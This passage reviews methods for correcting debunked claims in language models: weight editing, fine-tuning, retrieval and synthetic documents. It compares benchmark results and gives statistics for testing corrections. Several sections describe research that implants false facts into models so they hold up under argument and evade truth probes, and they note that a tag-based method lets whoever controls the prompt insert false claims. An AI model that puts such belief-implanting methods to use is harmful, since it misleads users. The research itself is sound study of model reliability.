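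The larger of the two MQuAKE collections contains 9,218 sets of questions about invented changes, and the other contains 1,868 about real ones. Zhong and colleagues wrote each question in three ways and counted a model as correct if it got any of them right. Even on this generous measure, GPT-J fell from 40.5% before editing to 7.4% after ROME had inserted the invented changes, although it recalled 88% of the edited facts. MEMIT inserted 96% of the facts, but the edited model scored 7.0%. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised ROME's score to 19.9%, about half the unedited model's score with the same prompt.

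### Why a model can state a fact but not use it

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) separates two kinds of questions that MQuAKE mixes. If the edit changes the last fact in the chain, the answer is the new fact itself, and a fine-tuned model gets 81–89% of these questions right. If the edit changes an earlier fact, the model has to use the new fact to find something else. Shi tested models on 213 of these harder questions without letting them write out any reasoning.

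One edit changed the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia". Another edit moved the invention of gelato to Portugal, but the model still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. The fine-tuned models recalled 97–100% of the new facts when asked directly and already knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step, so a failure to learn the facts does not fully explain these errors.

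| Percentage correct on the 213 harder questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning that includes reasoning practice | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning with Shi's added loss term | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The fourth row is the fairest baseline for the others. Even with facts from pretraining, these models complete the two steps only about half the time. Measured against that rate, ordinary fine-tuning does about two-fifths worse.

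Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's next word, near the final layers. The second step starts using the model's internal representation of "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" much earlier, in the middle layers, and fine-tuning leaves that representation largely unchanged. Such representations were closer to the new answer than to the old one in 23% of the questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% after.

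The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Shi took models that had learned the new facts in various ways and replaced that one representation with the one the original model forms when it reads the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on one form of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated country gave at most 20%. The models could therefore still take the second step.

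The remedy is to train the model to form the right representation. Let $d(s)$ be a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and let $h_t(d(s))$ be the model's internal vector at the end of that description in layer $t$. Let $e_t(o)$ be the original model's vector for the new answer $o$ in the sentence "This is about Latvia". The added term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2},$$

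which is zero when the two vectors match. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text and $w$ is 3. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes to the same kind of description for three other people, so that they don't become Latvian too.

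The last row of the table shows the results of training on the full loss. The method still outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, by 45–53% to 11–21%, under a stricter score that rejects answers that also mention the intermediate fact or the old answer. When Shi trained the representation toward an unrelated entity and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 15–23%.

Editing one fact can still damage others. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 26–42% of facts that involve the same relation but a different subject, and Shi's method preserved 46–66%. For hydroxychloroquine, these would include facts about other COVID-19 treatments. A correction about hydroxychloroquine could make a model wrongly output that dexamethasone doesn't work, although the RECOVERY trial found that this steroid saves lives. AlphaEdit preserved at least 93% of such facts, but models edited with it correctly answered only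 2–12% of questions in which a description replaced the edited subject's name. This is consistent with AlphaEdit's score of zero in the RippleEdits run.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also traces the failure to where the model stores the new fact. A model has to find the intermediate fact in an earlier layer than the one that supplies the final answer. ROME edits a single layer, which is too late for some questions and too early for others. When the researchers copied each edit into six layers of GPT-J, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. But this is a poor remedy, because the edited model's preference for the true answer about other subjects fell from 76% to 17% and its writing became highly repetitive.

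### Does the model need practice at reasoning?

Gao and colleagues argue instead that models fail to use new facts because training rarely requires them to, so their method includes practice questions that depend on the new fact. On the invented changes from MQuAKE, Qwen3-32B answered 89% of multi-step questions correctly after this practice, compared with 36% after the same training on reworded direct questions. Copying can't easily explain the difference, because both versions of the model had learned the same new facts.

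Shi also tried this kind of practice, and it improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only 4 to 8 points. But Shi used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, about five practice questions per edit and a separate adapter for each edit, whereas Gao and colleagues used much larger models and taught many facts together. Gao and colleagues also didn't separate out the questions whose answer is the new fact itself.

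Shi gives stronger evidence than Gao and colleagues about what goes wrong inside a small model, because changing one representation restored much of the lost accuracy. But Gao and colleagues' results are more useful to a provider, since they come from larger models that were allowed to reason. Both explanations could be right, because practice might work in large models partly by changing the representations that Shi identified. Measuring those representations in Qwen3-32B before and after practice would test this.

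When Gao and colleagues used realistic changes, practice made much less difference. Training on direct questions alone gave 88.7% on multi-step questions, and practice raised this to 93.8%.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, so the results for Qwen3-32B in that mode are probably the most relevant to providers. The table gives its accuracy on multi-step questions.

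| Training method | Realistic changes, immediate answer | Realistic changes, with reasoning | Invented changes, immediate answer | Invented changes, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4% | 4% | 18% | 14% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87% | 84% | 24% | 27% |
| Practice, trained on answers only | 94% | 94% | 89% | 44% |
| Practice, trained on reasoning and answers | – | 90% | – | 83% |

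Reasoning helped most when the changes were realistic and a question required two or three new facts at once. On those questions, it raised the accuracy of the model trained only on answers from 72% to 99%. With invented changes, reasoning halved the same training method's score. In one case the model first recalled the invented fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then labelled it "fictional" and went back to what it had learned in pretraining. Training on written reasoning largely prevented this, but accuracy on the realistic questions that combined several new facts fell to 58%.

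For methods that edit weights directly, reasoning can undo even the original correction. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, AlphaEdit's success on direct questions about realistic changes fell from 96.5% to 17.5%, and ROME's fell from 90% to 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning's fell only from 100% to 96.5%. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem, in which an edit can produce the right next word while the model's reasoning still returns to outdated knowledge. The model may also invent a plausible explanation to make its reasoning coherent. *CRANE* (2026) reports a similar failure in reasoning models that read images, which can store an edit correctly and then reject it because the picture contradicts it.

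An edited model might therefore answer "ineffective" when it responds at once, but recommend the drug when it reasons first, because its reasoning brings in the early French study and the FDA's authorisation. Including the reasons for the verdict in the training text should make this less likely. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a background story always worked better than a bare statement of the new fact. When the teacher model had only the bare statement, it sometimes reasoned that it had to accept the user's claim even though the claim conflicted with reality. The student model then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

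### From substituted facts to debunked claims

Invented changes are a harder test than most corrections in one respect. If an edit makes Swedish the official language of Japan, almost everything else the model has learned about Japan conflicts with it. A true verdict about a drug fits much better with what the model has learned about medicine. But a model trained in the spring of 2020 would also have learned many arguments for hydroxychloroquine, so that correction probably falls between the realistic changes and the invented ones in difficulty.

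These tests also add or replace facts but never withdraw one without a replacement, which affects what should count as an error. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME. Of these, 45% were something like "unknown", and only 20.5% were the old answer. RippleEdits counts "unknown" as a failure because each question has a new correct answer, but "unknown" could be the right reply when a claim has been judged "unsettled".

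The size of the models tested is another reason for caution. The largest has 175 billion weights and dates from the GPT-3 generation, and most have 14 billion or fewer. Larger models do somewhat better. On Shi's harder questions, ordinary fine-tuning scored 38% with a 14-billion-weight model and 30% with the 7-billion-weight version. But this gain is weak evidence about current commercial models, which are far more capable and usually reason before answering.

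The largest gap is between chains of encyclopedia facts and advice. Whether someone should ask for a prescription depends on the drug's benefit, its risks, the alternatives and the patient's other illnesses, and no database lists the correct answer. The closest evidence is that Slocum and colleagues succeeded with varied training documents. A provider using their method could write the important consequences into the documents. For example, one document could be a hospital purchasing plan that leaves out hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, and another could be a travel clinic leaflet that still recommends the drug against malaria where it works.

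## Which method does best when all are given the same updates?

Models using retrieval answered the most questions correctly in two comparisons where they searched a store that held only the new facts. Retrieval did poorly in a third comparison, on cancer trials, because the search usually missed the right document. Fine-tuning did better there. In a fourth comparison, models trained on varied documents were the best at holding on to the new facts when challenged. Editing the weights directly did badly in all four. None of these comparisons began with a model that had learned a debunked claim, so the rankings apply to corrections only indirectly.

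### Half a million changes to Wikidata

The largest comparison is by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 questions with answers. They gave this test, called WikiBigEdit, to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights in eight successive batches. After each batch, they asked the original questions, reworded versions, and versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate. They also asked two-step questions and questions about similar facts that should have stayed the same.

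The editing methods ROME and MEMIT lost nearly all their accuracy in Llama 2 within about 250 updates. WISE, which writes edits into a copy of part of the network, matched retrieval for the first few hundred updates but had fallen back to its starting accuracy by 10,000. MEMIT avoided collapse when it inserted 10,000 facts in one calculation, but the edited model answered fewer of the questions correctly than the unedited one. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit or the more durable methods of 2026, so it probably makes editing look worse than it now is.

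The table averages the results of the other methods over the five models and all eight batches.

| | Original question | Reworded | In character | Two-step | Similar fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 45% | 43% | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| LoRA | 53% | 47% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| LoRA with merging | 63% | 58% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Retrieval | 97% | 84% | 73% | 49% | 54% |

The paper's text gives a lower figure, 78.6%, for retrieval on reworded questions. It also reports that 82% of the questions were unsolved before any update, which doesn't fit a starting accuracy of 45%, so it must have used two standards of correctness. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

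Plain LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then its accuracy fell to its starting level or below. Its average also includes Mistral, a model that the training broke. Merging makes LoRA last longer by averaging the old and newly trained weights after each batch, with the new ones counting for only a quarter of the average. The merged model learned less at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and was still learning new facts at the end.

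Few providers would need to correct claims on this scale. A provider correcting five claims a day, with ten updates per claim, would take more than five years to reach the point where plain LoRA declined.

Retrieval was easier in this test than it would be in a web search. The store held the question-and-answer pairs themselves and nothing that promoted a false claim. For an original question, the software only had to find the identical entry, and the model only had to copy the answer. The result is a fair guide to what a provider could achieve with its own database of corrections, especially if it stored each correction under several phrasings, but it is weak evidence about searching the open web. Even in this store, accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches fell as entries accumulated, because the software had more chances to pick the wrong one.

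The software also had trouble with two-step questions, finding both of the necessary facts for only 10% of them. For example, answering "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires knowing that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the second fact. Even with both facts, the models answered little better than with only the first.

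Retrieval also made the models slower, at most doubling the time they took to process a question. Fine-tuning added almost nothing.

### When the search has to find the right clinical trial

A test based on cancer treatment is much closer to the hydroxychloroquine case and ranks the methods in almost the opposite order. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) takes its updates from HemOnc.org, a database that records which of two treatments did better in a clinical trial. Each update is a statement that one treatment is superior to, inferior to or no different from another for a particular cancer and stage of treatment. A finding that patients on hydroxychloroquine did no better than patients on usual care would fit this format exactly.

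The study compared twelve methods of updating five models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The updates were 283 results published since the start of 2025, given in 48 weekly batches. Before the updates, the models chose the right one of three answers 35% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

| Method | Gain on the original question | Gain when reworded | Gain when the treatments swap places |
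|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | 60 points | 51 points | 14 points |
| Fine-tuning, average of three LoRA methods | 49 points | 36 points | 19 points |
| GRACE | 46 points | about 0 | about 0 |
| Keyword search | 11 points | about 0 | about 0 |

MEMOIR, like GRACE, is an editing method that stores corrections in an added memory and leaves the original weights unchanged. The methods that rewrite weights did much worse, with MEMIT gaining 21 points on the original questions and AlphaEdit losing 9.

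Retrieval did so badly mainly because the store also contained decades of older trial abstracts, many of them about the same drugs and cancers. The keyword search included the right abstract in its first three results only about 40% of the time, and never for open requests to recommend a treatment. Those requests named the disease and the stage but no treatments, so they contained few of the words that distinguished the right abstract from the others. When the researchers supplied the right abstract directly, scores on the comparison questions rose sharply, although the models still made limited use of it in open recommendations.

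A chatbot could fail the same way if the provider has filed its correction only under "hydroxychloroquine" and someone asks "What should my father take for COVID-19?" Filing it under "COVID-19" as well would be an easy precaution.

No method, including fine-tuning, improved the open recommendations. This is worrying, because people who ask about a drug usually want advice. But small improvements would have been hard to detect. Two clinicians who checked a sample of answers agreed only 62% of the time on which treatment an answer favoured, and the AI judge agreed with them 51% of the time.

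Fine-tuned models also forgot quickly. After later batches, they had lost 20 to 30 points of their gain on earlier facts, although they had received fewer than 300 updates. Batch size probably explains much of the contrast with WikiBigEdit, where each batch contained at least 26,790 facts. MedKIT's weekly batches averaged six facts, probably too few for the side effects of individual facts to cancel out. The fine-tuning method that replayed earlier examples retained the most. A provider's batches would also be small, which is a strong reason to retrain on all its corrections together.

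There was little penalty for updating more often. The methods performed much the same with daily batches as with weekly ones.

### The ranking for reasoning models

In newer comparisons, retrieval outperforms weight editing even more clearly when the model reasons before it answers. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* tested a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights. The related questions in the table cover other names for the subject, reversed relations and consequences.

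| After a series of updates | New facts | Reworded questions | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8% |
| Retrieval | 90% | 90% | 45% |

Retrieval still led when the updates described whole events, which change several linked facts at once, while AlphaEdit did much worse than on single facts. The retrieval store again held only the new facts. Many debunked claims are about events, including invented ones like the power-station fire, so event updates are a more realistic test for them than a change of chief executive.

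But editing sometimes does better than fine-tuning. Park and Jo restricted fine-tuning until it did about as little damage to unrelated facts as MEMIT did. With damage matched, MEMIT was substantially better at applying the new fact to reworded questions. They used LLaDA, which doesn't generate text from left to right, so the result may not hold for ordinary chatbots. Still, it is a useful check on rankings in which the methods did different amounts of damage.

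### Which corrections survive an argument?

A correction also has to hold up when a user disputes it. Slocum and colleagues call this robustness and treat it as one part of "belief depth". The other two are whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it (generality) and whether it represents the fact internally the way it represents things it learned in pretraining.

They taught a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 one false fact at a time, choosing 24 facts that ranged from plausible to absurd.

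| Type of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Hydroxychloroquine's supposed benefit would have fallen between the second and third types. It was conceivable, and rejecting it required evidence most people could not assess for themselves.

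The researchers compared prompting, editing, and synthetic document fine-tuning. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. For editing, they broke the false story into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit.

To test generality for the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, models had to write smart-oven code, write safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests stated the fact. Prompted and document-trained models usually followed the false facts they had been given, except absurd ones, while edited models mostly did not.

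The first two methods performed differently on the robustness tests. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, but they held facts that contradicted basic science less firmly. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

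AlphaEdit had trouble with facts that take more than a few words to state. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short enough to edit, but the model can't connect it to a particular vote. Adding the state, year and subject makes the internal vector that AlphaEdit edits less specific to the amendment. Using more rewrites of each claim did not solve the problem. A precise verdict about hydroxychloroquine would be difficult for the same reason.

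For the internal test, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true from false statements using the model's internal vectors. The probe usually classified both prompted and document-trained falsehoods as true. They then built a stricter probe to detect implanted falsehoods on topics it had not seen. It detected most of them, but missed all the document-trained claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. This suggests that plausible trained facts can look much like ordinary knowledge inside a model. A probe can also react to irrelevant features, such as the unusual number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

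Longer reasoning did little to weaken facts taught with documents. The researchers used several methods to make Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and it seldom reversed its position partway through. Weight edits seem less durable. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reports that the edited DeepSeek-R1 model often returned to outdated knowledge while reasoning. The document method also worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones. It worked exceptionally well with GPT-4.1, although the researchers had to use invented conversations instead of documents.

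Search results overrode what a model had learned in training far more effectively than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models often abandoned the falsehood. Detailed false search results also misled the original model, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining. A chatbot that learned the hydroxychloroquine verdict in training could still repeat the old claim after retrieving a persuasive page that supports it.

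The same experiments compared several ways of presenting the evidence. It had the least effect in the system prompt and the most when it appeared to come from the web. A provider could test whether a correction works better as a retrieved web page than as a standing notice in the system prompt.

### Why false facts are an imperfect stand-in for corrections

In these robustness tests, the pressure on the model was always toward the truth. The prompted falsehood conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining, and the opponent in the debate could cite real evidence. With a notice that hydroxychloroquine doesn't help hospital patients, the pressure would come from a user who insists that it does. Current models have learned about the trials that refuted the claim, so more reasoning should make them more likely to follow the notice.

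If a model's cutoff was in the spring of 2020, before the claim was refuted, telling it to reason from what it knew could have led it back to the claim. The poor results for prompting probably understate how well it works on old claims that have resurfaced, but they may be about right for claims debunked after the cutoff.

A fact's prior plausibility also matters. Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well how deeply a model would adopt a falsehood from the probability the model gave it before training. Models should therefore adopt most true verdicts more deeply, but might not do so for one that surprised even experts.

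In a side experiment closer to debunking, the researchers began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also listed the false statements. The models could recognise the warning when asked, but training on the documents still implanted every type of fact except the obvious falsehoods about as well as it did without the warning.

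A provider that trains on collections of false claims should therefore not rely on labels to counteract them. Fact-checks are probably safer than these documents because they argue against the claim throughout, whereas the documents gave a warning and then asserted the claim. Still, it would be sensible to leave out long quotations from the people who spread the claim.

### Combining speed and depth

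Two recent methods try to get a model to make fuller use of a correction in its context, so that the provider doesn't have to retrain the model for each new claim.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes fine-tuning one model on documents about thousands of false facts. A short statement of the fact, inside a special tag, comes before each document, and the model learns to write as though whatever is in the tag were true. Anyone who controls the system prompt can then put a new fact in the tag, and it takes effect immediately.

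The test used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that adopted the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% without training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Under sustained challenge, the trained model still gave up facts more readily than models trained separately on each one, but it was better at distinguishing real people and places from invented ones, an ability that separate training damaged.

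These percentages don't directly measure how well each method corrects claims, because the test counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned the prompt as its source. The untrained model usually did this when it followed a fact in the tag. Providers would often want that mention, since a good answer about hydroxychloroquine should say where the verdict came from. Training a model to accept whatever the tag contains also creates a security risk, because the model would accept a false claim there too.

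*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) builds on retrieval instead. It trains a model once on examples of reasoning with updated facts, some stated in news-style text, and then retrieves the relevant update for each question. This addresses the difficulty models in WikiBigEdit had combining retrieved facts. It would not help with questions like those in MedKIT for which the search finds nothing.

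### What each ranking measures

The results of WikiBigEdit and the belief-depth tests are compatible, because neither included the method that did best in the other. Fine-tuning in WikiBigEdit used bare questions and answers instead of varied documents. Slocum and colleagues' prompting always gave the model the fact, so it measured how well a model uses a correction that has already been found. MedKIT explains much of the remaining difference by showing how far retrieval's performance can fall when the correction is hard to find.

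The best method therefore depends on the claim. A well-organised database suits thousands of minor corrections like those in WikiBigEdit. A belief that people will defend for years, as some did with hydroxychloroquine, is closer to the cases in the belief-depth tests and may justify training on documents.

The table shows how the methods rate on the six criteria for a good correction. Ratings marked **M** are based on measurements, usually in research models, and those marked **I** are inferred from how the method works or from related evidence.

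| Criterion | Database of corrections | System-prompt notice | Weight editing | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Fine-tuning on varied documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes once someone has written the entry (I) | Hours, in one real case (M) | Seconds to compute (M), longer to test (I) | Hours to days (I) | About 8 hours to 6 days (I) |
| Reach to reworded questions | Good in a clean store, poor among many similar documents (M) | Weak in a small model (M), probably better in current ones (I) | Varies widely by method (M) | Moderate (M) | Good for implanted falsehoods (M) |
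| Reach to consequences | Poor if the question doesn't name the subject (M) | Good for implanted falsehoods (M) | Poor (M) | Poor in small models, better in one larger model (M) | Good for implanted falsehoods (M) |
| Locality | Good (M) | Good for unrelated questions, less certain for the drug's other uses (I) | Poor after many edits (M) | Some damage (M) | Fair, though the model may raise the subject unprompted (M) |
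| Retention | Entries last, but matching gets harder as the store grows (M) | Lasts while the notice stays in the prompt (I) | Poor with older methods, better with those of 2026 (M) | Poor in small successive batches, good when trained together (M) | Uncertain over a long series of corrections (I) |
| Ease of undoing | Easy (I) | Easy (I) | Hard, unless the method stores edits separately (I) | Moderate if the provider keeps separate adapters (I) | Moderate if the provider keeps separate adapters (I) |

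## How can a provider test a correction, and undo it if the verdict changes?

A provider can test a correction by asking the model a few hundred varied questions before and after the change. Undoing a correction takes minutes if it is a database entry, but may require retraining if it is in the model's weights. Deciding when to undo one is harder. Facebook withdrew a verdict about the origin of COVID-19 after 107 days. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its public position on vaccines and autism, although many studies had found no link.

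### What to ask

These questions would test the hydroxychloroquine correction.

| Kind of question | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Does hydroxychloroquine help people in hospital with COVID-19?" | No, with the trial evidence |
| Reworded | "is plaquenil any use for covid" | The same verdict |
| Leading | "What dose of hydroxychloroquine clears COVID-19 fastest?" | Rejects the premise at the start |
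| Consequence | "Should our care home stock hydroxychloroquine for a COVID-19 outbreak?" | Advises against it |
| Neighbouring fact | "I take hydroxychloroquine for lupus. Should I stop?" | The same advice as before the correction |
| Other language | Any of these, written by a native speaker of Hindi | The same verdict |
| Long conversation | The user objects for eight turns and cites the early French study | Acknowledges the study and keeps the verdict |

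The provider should first ask the uncorrected model every test question. For neighbouring facts, the provider needs these earlier answers to check whether the correction changed them. For the other questions, a correct answer after the correction is evidence that it worked only if the model answered incorrectly before. If the correction is in the weights, the provider should also run the test with web search switched off, because a search could supply the right answer and hide a failed edit.

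Open questions should make up a large share of the test. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers a February 2025 audit in which researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five health categories. According to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, open questions left more room for bad answers, and many answers hedged in a way that presented unscientific claims as equal to scientific ones. A grader should therefore fail an answer that lists arguments for and against hydroxychloroquine and leaves the patient to choose.

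An answer can also avoid the false claim without helping the user. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test in which staff at a University of Pennsylvania behavioural economics centre asked ChatGPT for key papers on the health risks of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. ChatGPT replied that it would separate papers on real adverse effects from those later contradicted or retracted, but then listed no papers. A grader who looked only for false claims would have passed this answer.

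### How many questions are enough?

Suppose that the model answers a proportion $p$ of users' questions wrongly, and that the provider tests it on $n$ of them, drawn independently. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 5% and 59 questions, this is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485.$$

If the true error rate were 5% or more, a run of 59 correct answers would happen less than 5% of the time. This is what 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% means. A run of 58 isn't enough, because $0.95^{58} \approx 0.0510$. The same calculation gives the run length needed for other error limits.

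| Error rate to rule out | Questions needed with no errors | Questions needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The provider has to decide how many questions to ask and how many errors to allow before it starts. If it keeps adding questions until the model passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds. Requiring a perfect score will also reject many good corrections, because a model with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of answering 59 questions without an error.

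The result applies only to the whole mixture of questions. If five of the 59 concern lupus, five correct answers rule out only error rates above 45% for that group. To apply the 5% limit separately to all seven kinds of question, the provider needs $7 \times 59 = 413$ questions. Even a 5% error rate is too high for some kinds of question. If 10,000 lupus patients asked whether to stop their medicine, 500 could get the wrong advice, so 299 questions would be a better minimum for that group. In the 2025 health audit, each chatbot answered ten questions per category, so even ten correct answers would have ruled out only error rates above 26%.

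### Why rewordings are not separate trials

Ten wordings of one question provide less information than ten different questions, because a model's answers to the wordings are correlated. For example, a tester could collect 60 answers by asking six questions about hydroxychloroquine in ten wordings each. A model that wrongly recommends stockpiling the drug in response to one wording will probably do so for most of the others.

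A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of wordings per question and $\rho$ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for identical results. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 answers count as about 11 trials, and a perfect score supports an error rate below roughly 24%. With $\rho = 1$ they count as six, and the limit rises to 39%. Asking the same wording again and again has the same weakness, since it mainly measures random variation in the model's answers.

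The best remedy is to use many different questions, ideally ones that users have asked. Testers can also allow for the correlation in their statistics. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese test collection of 1,913 claims taken from chatbots' answers to only 85 questions. To judge whether differences between models were significant, they resampled whole questions 10,000 times, keeping all the claims from each question together. Resampling doesn't help when a model makes no errors, because every resample then has none either. In that case, the cautious choice is to count each question once, however many wordings of it were tested.

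### New claims that old knowledge settles

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu*, found that a claim published after a model's knowledge cutoff often doesn't test whether an update worked, because the model may already be able to produce similar evidence from memory. They collected 901 claims published between October and December 2025, had six models write a fact-check of each from memory, and compared the models' evidence with that in the published fact-checks. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims showed high overlap on all three of their measures.

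One of these claims was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could refute it if it knew that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. Another was that Britons over 60 could get a free lifetime exemption from the television licence, which contradicts rules in force since 2020.

When the models could search the web, they scored up to 11.3 points higher in macro-F1 on the high-overlap claims than on the rest. The effect on a whole test is smaller because most claims don't have high overlap. Gemini 3.0 Pro judged 71.4% of the high-overlap claims correctly and 60.9% of the others, so including the high-overlap claims raised its overall accuracy by about 2.4 points. The ranking also changed with the choice of claims, with Gemini 3.0 Flash scoring the highest macro-F1 on the high-overlap claims and GPT-5.2 doing best on the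 rest.

The percentages are approximate, since the two measures that compare meaning agreed with human judges only 76% and 82% of the time. A provider can avoid the problem more simply, because its test of the uncorrected model shows which questions the model could already answer. The provider should exclude those questions when calculating how much the correction helped, but keep them in later tests in case another update makes the model answer them wrongly.

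### Verdicts that hold only on a date

A test can also go out of date. The statement "The FDA authorises emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19" was true on 1 June 2020 and false on 16 June. A provider that wrote its test questions in May and reused them in July would have marked correct answers as wrong.

Niwa and colleagues attached a date, a source and the deciding passage to each verdict. The answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example when a government agency rules on whether a product works. Stating the date in the prompt changed macro-F1 by up to 0.063, and the change was significant for three of the six models. The other three seem to have used the same knowledge whatever the date, so adding a date to the prompt isn't a reliable fix.

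Their results also show a risk in using a small model as the grader. LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, labelled 54% of claims as supported when they gave it only the claim and the deciding passage. When they added the original question and the full answer, it labelled 93% as supported, although the prompt told it to judge only the claim. The two commercial models were much less affected. A provider that uses a small model should show it one claim at a time, with the date and the passage, and have people check a sample of its grades.

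### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

*An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a Facebook post that the company kept extending, shows that a verdict can change within months. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook began removing the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". It stopped removing the claim on 26 May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. Reuters reported in *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) that the change came as President Biden announced he had ordered aides to find answers about the origin.

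Facebook had moved the claim from "false" to "unsettled" without declaring it true. The February list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, and the May announcement did not change that entry. A provider needs to be able to change one verdict without changing the others.

The exact wording of the claim matters too. "The virus is man-made" and "the virus leaked from a laboratory" are separate claims, because a natural virus can also leak from a laboratory. Someone testing a correction to the first should treat the second as a neighbouring question.

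A wrong verdict can do a lot of damage when software applies it automatically. In March 2020, Facebook used about 4,000 fact-checking articles to put warnings on about 40 million posts, or roughly 10,000 per article. A chatbot can repeat one mistaken correction just as widely.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In August 2025, the CDC still stated on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November, the agency replaced the page. The CDC now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to infants.

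The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. In a footnote on the April 2026 version of the page, it explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. By September it had replaced this footnote with a general remark about the causes of autism. Other CDC and FDA pages still stated that studies had found no link, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). A search tool could therefore retrieve opposite verdicts from the same agency, or even the same page.

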